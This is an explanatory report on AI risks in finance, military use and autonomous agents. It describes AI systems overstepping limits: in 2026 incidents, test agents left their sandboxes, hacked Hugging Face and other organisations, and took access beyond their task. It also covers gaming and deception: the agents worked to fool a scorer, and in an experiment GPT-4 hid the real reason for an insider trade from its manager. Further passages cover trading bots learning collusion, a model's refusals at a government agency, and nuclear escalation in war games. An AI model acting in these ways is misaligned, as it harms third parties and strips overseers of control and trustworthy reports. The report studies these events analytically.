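The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, covers all four routes to some extent. It draws on a 2024 survey in which 75% of British financial firms said they already used AI. Firms classed only 2% of their uses as fully autonomous. The three most frequently named suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all mentions.

The central bank worried that firms using similar models or data might misjudge the same risk. Suppose ten lenders each have a 1 in 20 chance of badly underestimating the risk of home loans. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five make the mistake is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten rely on the same model, the chance is 1 in 20. This could be true even if every lender had tested the model carefully and found it better than the one it replaced.

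People can make the same mistake together without AI, as many did with American mortgages before 2008. Language models might reduce some kinds of herding. For *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve Board repeated classic trading experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and less on what others did than human traders had. But the researchers could get the models to herd by telling them to maximise profit in situations where following others was profitable.

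The experiment is about traders copying one another, but the Bank of England is concerned that firms could separately reach the same wrong answer. A trader who ignores the crowd doesn't prevent that if everyone else relies on the same adviser.

### The flash crash of 2010

Automated trading can turn an ordinary sale into a crash within minutes. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, the company set the program's sales target at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

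High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has appeared.

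The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The Dow Jones index of leading shares dropped nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, before recovering most of the loss that afternoon. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safety system paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

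The programs were fast, had permission to trade and reacted to one another. None of them needed to be intelligent. Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with large orders he meant to cancel. American authorities said he had contributed to the crash, although how much is disputed. A more capable AI might recognise such a spiral and stop selling. But if many systems recognised it at once and all stopped buying, the fall would get worse.

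### Trading programs that learn to collude

A trading system that learns from its results may find harmful strategies nobody taught it. The Bank of England warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested a related danger, collusion, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They built a simulated market in which a few well-informed trading programs learned by trial and error. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and all made higher profits as a result.

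The researchers found two ways this happened. When there was little random trading, the programs learned to punish cheating. Each limited its trading until an unusually large price movement suggested that one of them had traded too much. They then all traded aggressively for a time, which made cheating unprofitable. When random trading was heavy, they colluded through a shared flaw in how they learned. A program that lost money on an aggressive strategy through bad luck tended to abandon that strategy for good, so all of them gradually came to trade cautiously.

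This harmed other investors because the market became less liquid, which makes trading more expensive, and prices reflected less of what the informed traders knew. Competition law would be hard to apply in such a case because there is no agreement to prosecute. However, the market was simple and stable, and the programs had a very long time to learn. In a real market, new firms can enter and undercut the others.

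Language models can collude as well, though most of the evidence comes from shops rather than financial markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms and found that it quickly settled on high prices. Seemingly harmless changes to its instructions affected how high the prices were. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded three competitors to fix prices in a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the result is weak evidence of how it would behave under ordinary instructions.

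### An agent with its own accounts

An agent that can move money by itself needs no special skill to cause a large loss. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software had live access to the market and placed orders without a person approving each one. Investors rescued the firm, and trading continued in the wider market.

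A more capable agent might also hide what it had done. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, GPT-4 managed a simulated investment portfolio under pressure to improve its results. It received an insider tip, traded on it despite knowing that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. The researchers had designed the pressure, but to do this the model needed only permission to trade and to write its own report.

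Banks check their customers' identities, so an AI agent would normally need a person or company to open an account for it. It could create a cryptocurrency wallet without that help. With money, it could rent computers or hire people, which matters more for the danger from AI agents than for financial stability. Even $1 billion is too little to destabilise a large economy, unless the agent borrows heavily or trades in a small market.

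### What the existing safeguards can absorb

Trading halts are the best defense against automated trading that moves too fast for people to correct. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. They did so four times in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Cryptocurrency markets have no common halt. A pause gives people time to find a faulty program, but it helps less when firms rely on the same model, because they may all get the same bad advice when trading resumes.

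Reversing payments works well for small thefts. Customers can dispute card payments, and exchanges cancelled thousands of absurdly priced trades after the flash crash. But large payments between banks are usually final, so that the recipient can safely pass the money on. Bangladesh's central bank recovered only part of the money stolen from it. Reversing a transaction also requires accurate records, which an attacker could corrupt.

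Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors do. Regulators require banks to hold some of it against cyberattacks, although Bloomberg notes that this risk is harder to measure than the risk of a bad loan. Central banks can also lend to a sound bank whose customers all want their money at once. Neither safeguard can restore deleted accounts, and a central bank can't easily lend through a payment system that has stopped working or to a bank whose records it can't trust. Banks therefore also need separate backups of their records and practice at restoring them.

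### How much control would threaten welfare

The UK government's science office listed control over financial systems among the things an AI might need to threaten human survival. An AI with much less control could threaten people's welfare, but the amount of money involved is a poor measure of the damage. The flash crash wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off share values for a few minutes and did most people no lasting harm.

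A better measure is how many people can't pay or borrow, and for how long. In a 2026 survey of 25 central banks, more than 70% said a 24-hour total failure of key payment systems would be a "critical" or "significant" threat to financial stability, according to a Reuters article reposted by seemorerocks (2026) in *JUST IN*. Only 8% said offline payments would be widely available. Visa alone handles about $15 trillion a year, or some $41 billion a day. After a one-day failure, most of those payments would be late rather than lost, but a family without cash might have trouble buying food or medicine.

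A reasonable threshold for a dangerous capability would be the ability to stop or falsify most payments in a large economy for several days and to defeat the backups. An attacker would have to get into several banks and networks, or into a supplier they share, and stay there while defenders tried to remove the intruder. A state could plausibly attempt this, and criminals with a powerful model might cause the same disruption by accident while trying to steal money. Nobody has publicly shown that a current AI agent could carry out such an attack alone.

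Shared errors could cause comparable harm even if every payment system kept working. The United States lost more than eight million jobs after the lending mistakes that led to the 2008 crisis. An AI could help cause another such crisis without accounts or hostile aims if it had enough influence over many lenders' decisions.

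## Military systems, the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and war-game experiments

Armed forces buy frontier models and deliberately connect them to classified data and sometimes to weapons, whereas an AI that stole from a bank would normally have to break in or use somebody's login. The people who direct these military models are officers of a lawful government.

Safeguards against misuse do little when the user is a military. An identity check only confirms that the user is a real officer, and a developer may relax its filters for a military customer. A state usually has everything it needs to attack except a reason that outweighs the risk of retaliation, and a state at war believes it has that reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask first whether the actor they worry about is a human, an AI system or a combination of the two. In a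 military headquarters it is usually a combination, because officers set the aim while the model influences what they see and how quickly they act.

### Advice, approval and control

Suppose a drone films a lorry near a front line. At the lowest degree of influence, an AI model only advises. It might flag the lorry as resembling ammunition carriers seen nearby last week, and an officer weighs this against everything else he knows. At the next degree, the model proposes the target, the weapon and the time of the strike, and acts only if the officer approves. At the highest degree, the model controls the weapon. The officer sends the drone to an area with orders to attack ammunition lorries, and nobody checks the footage before the drone strikes.

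An AI system that only recommends targets can end up choosing them, without any change in the rules, if people approve its recommendations with little checking. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, although they knew that about 10% of the names were wrong. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' figures are right, up to about 3,700 people were marked by mistake, and 20 seconds was too little time to identify them.

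Weapons that fire by themselves are older than frontier AI. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot at an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor, who might have only seconds to react. These guns have an easier task than the drone, because few harmless objects fly towards a ship as fast as a missile, whereas the drone has to distinguish lorries carrying ammunition from the majority that carry none.

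American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. A Defense Department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and before use. The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the department can rewrite its own directive. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on such weapons, but no treaty specifically bans them.

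### The demands and the ban

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, had a dispute over these degrees of delegation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the early events from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused on February 26.

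Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces had already used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and it worried about the effect of AI surveillance on citizens, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon held that once it has bought a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a vendor should not decide how it conducts operations. It also feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and get people killed.

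Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply the government. A few days later, on February 27, President Trump instead ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the label required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic and threatened a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. On March 6, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

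Even so, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This suggests that officers found Claude useful and hard to replace quickly, and makes it less likely that they considered it an immediate danger.

Other developers accepted the Pentagon's wording. xAI, Elon Musk's company, reportedly agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems shortly before the ban, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and provided for human responsibility for the use of force, which sounds like what Anthropic had asked for. But the wording OpenAI published limited autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires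 human control, so the limit could change if the department changed its policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law and the policy allowed more.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled largely for the company on August 27. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond. The government had argued that Anthropic could keep secret access to models it had installed in national security systems, but Lin found that it had no such access. She also pointed out that officials who truly feared sabotage would be unlikely to have tried to compel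 Anthropic to supply them, or to have continued discussing work with it on Mythos.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the risk depended on what the company did, not why. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company might add more, and so prevent the model from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary.

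There was some evidence for that fear, but not much. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later fixed the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could alter the government version of Claude after installation. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

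The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. The Washington judges accepted that the law in the California case requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but they read the 2018 law as requiring no such motive. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law required one too. On the majority's reading, the government could exclude almost any AI supplier, since every developer trains its model to refuse something. Anthropic made a similar point when it asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

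On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

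As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case. The Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in work for the department, but the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. On November 20, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, repeated that Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two prohibitions the courts described.

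### Whether a company or a government should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a weapon, and courts can stop an unlawful programme. Anthropic's board is unelected and could change the company's terms next month for commercial reasons or because its members dislike a particular war. If every supplier set its own limits, commanders would also have to remember which model refused which task, and would discover any mistake during a battle.

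This is a strong argument against a supplier's veto in the middle of an operation, but a weaker one against terms that both sides know before they sign. American drug companies have refused for years to sell their products for executions, so states that wanted those drugs have had to look elsewhere. The Pentagon could do the same, as Judge Lin said, and it soon had OpenAI and xAI as suppliers. The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify punishing the first one for speaking to the press.

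Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because its refusal may not change much. If rivals supply the same capability, the refusal does little to reduce the number of autonomous weapons. Small specialised programs can also guide a drone to a target without a frontier model. The refusal probably matters more for surveillance, because frontier models supply the capability that was missing, which is reading and connecting millions of records.

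"Any lawful use" also permits more than it seems to. American agencies have bought location data about citizens from commercial brokers without a warrant. A model could combine these data into a record of where millions of people sleep, work and worship, and each purchase might be legal. But Congress wrote the laws when nobody could read so many records, so they don't settle whether the government should do this. The same ability could help a leader use loyal AI forces to seize power at home.

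On both arguments, Congress is the best body to set the limits. It is elected, which answers the Pentagon's objection to companies setting them, and the department can't rewrite a statute as it can its own directive. Until Congress acts, the limits depend on contracts, most of which the public can't read.

### How researchers score escalation in war games

Anthropic's claim that models are too unreliable for lethal decisions is partly empirical. Researchers can't experiment on real wars, so they put models in charge of fictional countries in war games.

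In the early study *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model play eight nations for 14 simulated days. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences each day. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

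The war-game researchers gave each action points for severity. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a version of the scale that ran from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Totals on such a scale can mislead, because a nation that opened peace talks 30 times and then launched a nuclear attack would score zero.

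Elbaum and Panter repeated the peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and varied its instructions and its temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The average escalation score fell by 48% at the lowest temperature, and by 57% when they told the model to think about de-escalation before acting. The eight nations together took about six nuclear actions over ten simulations with the ordinary instructions, and none with the de-escalation prompt. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model, and the large effect of their prompt also shows how easily a different prompt could increase escalation.

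### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

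The players chose from 30 actions. They saw a description of each action but not the number Payne had given it. The numbers ran from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting position, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Signals such as nuclear alerts began at 125, and the limited use of nuclear weapons began at 450. To imitate accidents and unauthorised acts, the simulation had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more violent one. Only the player whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

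| Share of games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row represents one game for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a crisis about a feared first strike. In both of its games, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and an accident raised it to all-out war. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, or 20 of the 21. That figure may be too high, because a threat of strategic strikes scores 850 even if nobody fires anything. A count based on scores alone would therefore include a game in which a model went straight to the threat without using nuclear weapons.

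No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, with the opponent de-escalating after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

The most useful result for anyone testing a model is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost every time, and the median of its highest actions was 175. In games that ended on a fixed turn, that median rose to 900 and it won three quarters of the games. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario.

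### The larger test that followed

Nobody seems to have repeated Payne's tournament, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined related questions on a much larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and gave each of the 9,514 resulting prompts to eight models five times each. In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use.

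Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which looks far more dangerous in Payne's. Some of the difference comes from counting whole games rather than single decisions. A model that used a nuclear weapon in 2% of its decisions would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, the average length in Payne's tournament. That is still well below 64%, so the design of the game must account for much of the rest.

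Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States, which could reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

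### Why a game is not a command post

War-game results depend partly on the instructions and goals the models are given. In Payne's scenarios, some leaders were told that their opportunity might not come again, and one was described as unpredictable, so part of what looks like a model's personality came from its instructions. In another strategy game, *Age of LLM* (2026), 78% of matches under the final rules involved nuclear weapons, but peace counted only as a draw. The paper describes the result as partly an artefact of the game's goal.

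Real leaders can also consult allies, ask for more information or make a private offer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Real leaders also feel fear, which probably helped Kennedy and Khrushchev step back from war during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

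Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to human players, so their results can't be compared with how people would play them. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

A model may also behave more cautiously in reality than in a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when researchers asked them directly about a nuclear strike, but answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. This is only mildly reassuring, since military planners regularly play war games and could bypass a refusal this way without meaning to.

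So the experiments can't predict how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. But they give good reason to distrust any single answer, because the recommendation can change with a deadline or a sentence of context, or even when the prompt stays the same.

### Nuclear command and the warnings that reach it

No country is known to let a frontier model launch nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can order their use. Officers check codes to confirm the order is genuine, and two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other two are Israel, which has never officially acknowledged its weapons, and North Korea.

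On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, which the two countries had never done jointly before. The statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections, and neither side could easily check the other's software. It also covers only the decision, not the warning systems a president would rely on to know whether an attack is under way.

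Those systems matter because the president would have little time to decide how to respond to an attack. A missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. After officers had confirmed the warning and reached the president, he might have less than ten minutes. He would hear a summary rather than read the raw radar data, and an AI could write that summary.

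On September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly decided that it was a false alarm because he used information the system lacked. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

The rarity of real attacks is another reason to doubt an alarm. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor that never misses an attack gives a false alarm one day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%, although a briefing could truthfully describe the sensor as 99.9% reliable. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rate also sounds, the chance rises to about 91%. Now suppose an AI merges two reports from the same sensor into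 one confident paragraph. The chance is still about 1%, but a president who believes he has two confirmations may act as if it were 91%. A mistaken launch could kill many millions of people, though even firing every warhead might not cause extinction.

The risk grows as people get used to good advice. Rivera and colleagues warned that decision-makers who carry out a model's proposals with little thought have in effect let the model decide. The Federation of American Scientists lists this tendency, known as automation bias, among the main risks of AI as an ordinary technology, and adds that AI may shorten the time available to respond. Governments may also see an advantage in delegating decisions to AI. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because people have less power to call it off.

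AI could also make false alarms less likely, for instance by flagging that a signal looks like sunlight on clouds or that two reports share a source. Whether it helps depends on how officers use it. For military decision support and systems close to nuclear command, the Federation recommends stricter approval for riskier uses, independent review, records of what the system did, and tests of how people behave when they work with it. For example, a test could give officers a wrong summary during an exercise and measure how many ask for the original data.

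## AI agents as the dangerous actor

An AI system belongs on the list of actors when it selects a harmful step that its task doesn't call for, and most clearly when its instructions forbid that step. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack. By contrast, an officer who picks targets with an AI model still makes the decision to attack. A drone that loses its signal and crashes into a school doesn't qualify either, because it didn't select the school.

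An AI system can be an actor in this sense without being conscious or malicious. Calling it an actor doesn't excuse anyone, just as a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even though the dog chose whom to bite.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of characters called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the exercises. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% are impossible to solve in the intended way.

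OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On July 8, an agent with an impossible exercise left a request for help where other agents could read it. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

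Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without solving it, so they didn't need Hugging Face to get their answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected an automatic scorer to check their logs and reject flags obtained by cheating. From then on, they spent most of their effort trying to fool the scorer, and the investigators judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 gave some version of this motive in their written reasoning, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents. But OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

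The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with its public models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to this kind of test. Nolan's *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (2026) reported that the agents also broke into a customer's application at Modal Labs, a cloud company. From July 13 to July 19, the agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

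Investigators who read the agents' reasoning found many passages in which agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. A handful considered alerting a person, but none did. Before the investigators reported this, at the end of July, Fortune (2026) had written that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and a Hugging Face employee had thought it "wasn't trying to break things".

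The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Their counts of motives are therefore rough. The main events are much more certain, because Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own logs before it knew who was responsible.

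By early August OpenAI had spent 3 million hours of chip time on its investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) values that time at $4 million to $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. OpenAI also delayed its largest training runs. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it demanded $100 million from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

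### Other agents that went beyond their task

Anthropic searched its records after the attack and found three similar cases. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta has found that its AI also got into places it shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

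California's lawsuit, filed on November 16, lists more cases involving OpenAI. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while IBTimes UK notes that the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the complaint describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

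| Case | Task | Access granted | Access gained | Harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Break into test software through specified flaws | Isolated test machines | The internet, Hugging Face, other companies' services, an OpenAI research cluster | Stolen credentials, some private data, an expensive clean-up | Impossible exercises, missing monitors, habits learned in training |
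| Anthropic's three cases, from April | Cybersecurity tests | Test environments with faulty settings | Systems of three real organisations | Harmful package ran on 15 systems | Misconfigured tests, according to Anthropic |
| Australian government websites (alleged) | OpenAI's tests | None to the websites | Disputed until a court rules | Unproven | Inadequate safeguards, according to California |
| OpenAI training run, September 20 (partly alleged) | A training exercise | A sandbox, meaning an isolated computer | An outside chatbot | None reported | A gap that remained after OpenAI's repairs |

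The British phrase for how an AI might come to control a dangerous system was "given or gain". Most of the confirmed cases fall under "gain", because the agents reached things nobody had meant to give them. A list of an agent's permissions doesn't show everything it can do, so a safety review also has to cover what a capable agent could reach from the machines it is given, and whether anyone would notice.

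### Misconfiguration, capability and disposition

OpenAI made serious mistakes in setting up its tests. It gave some agents impossible exercises and enormous amounts of computing power, and left out the protections it uses for customers. It also had software that monitors models' reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

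These mistakes gave the agents an opportunity, but a weaker model couldn't have used it. AutoGPT, the 2023 agent that kept getting stuck in a loop, would have been harmless on the same machines. The 2026 agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws. They also divided the work among themselves, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with much more time.

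Disposition is what a system tends to do when it has the opportunity and the skill. OpenAI concluded that its model's disposition was as much to blame as the company's security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more common as training went on. Some of these attempts had earned the model a reward, which strengthened the habit. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased.

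But a model's disposition depends on its setting. In a later test, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It took only one agent to start the message board, though, so even a low rate can be too high when a company runs very many agents. If 2% of 30,000 agents misbehaved, that would be 600 agents, and at a hundredth of that rate there would still be six.

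A simulation by Britain's AISI shows how hard it is to separate disposition from capability. On September 28, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victims will install. The testers ran Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and every target was simulated, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public version would attack a real company.

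The figures also count only completed attacks. If two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, one that succeeded in 97% of its attempts would score about 29%, while one that succeeded in 21% would score about 6%. Astra may be more willing than its predecessor to attack forbidden targets, or just better at it. Testers would have to count failed attempts too to find out which.

### Early warning or badly set-up tools

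In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives her personal view that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. OpenAI also calls the attack a "warning shot" and says today's models could cause incidents in which people lose control.

The argument for alarm applies even if the agents didn't want power for its own sake. They were trying to pass a test, and they found that internet access, passwords and hiding their actions from the scorer would help. Some then began collecting access for the group without a specific use for it. If trying to pass a test can lead to this, a more capable system with a bigger task might take over much more, and so gain the control over important systems that current models lack.

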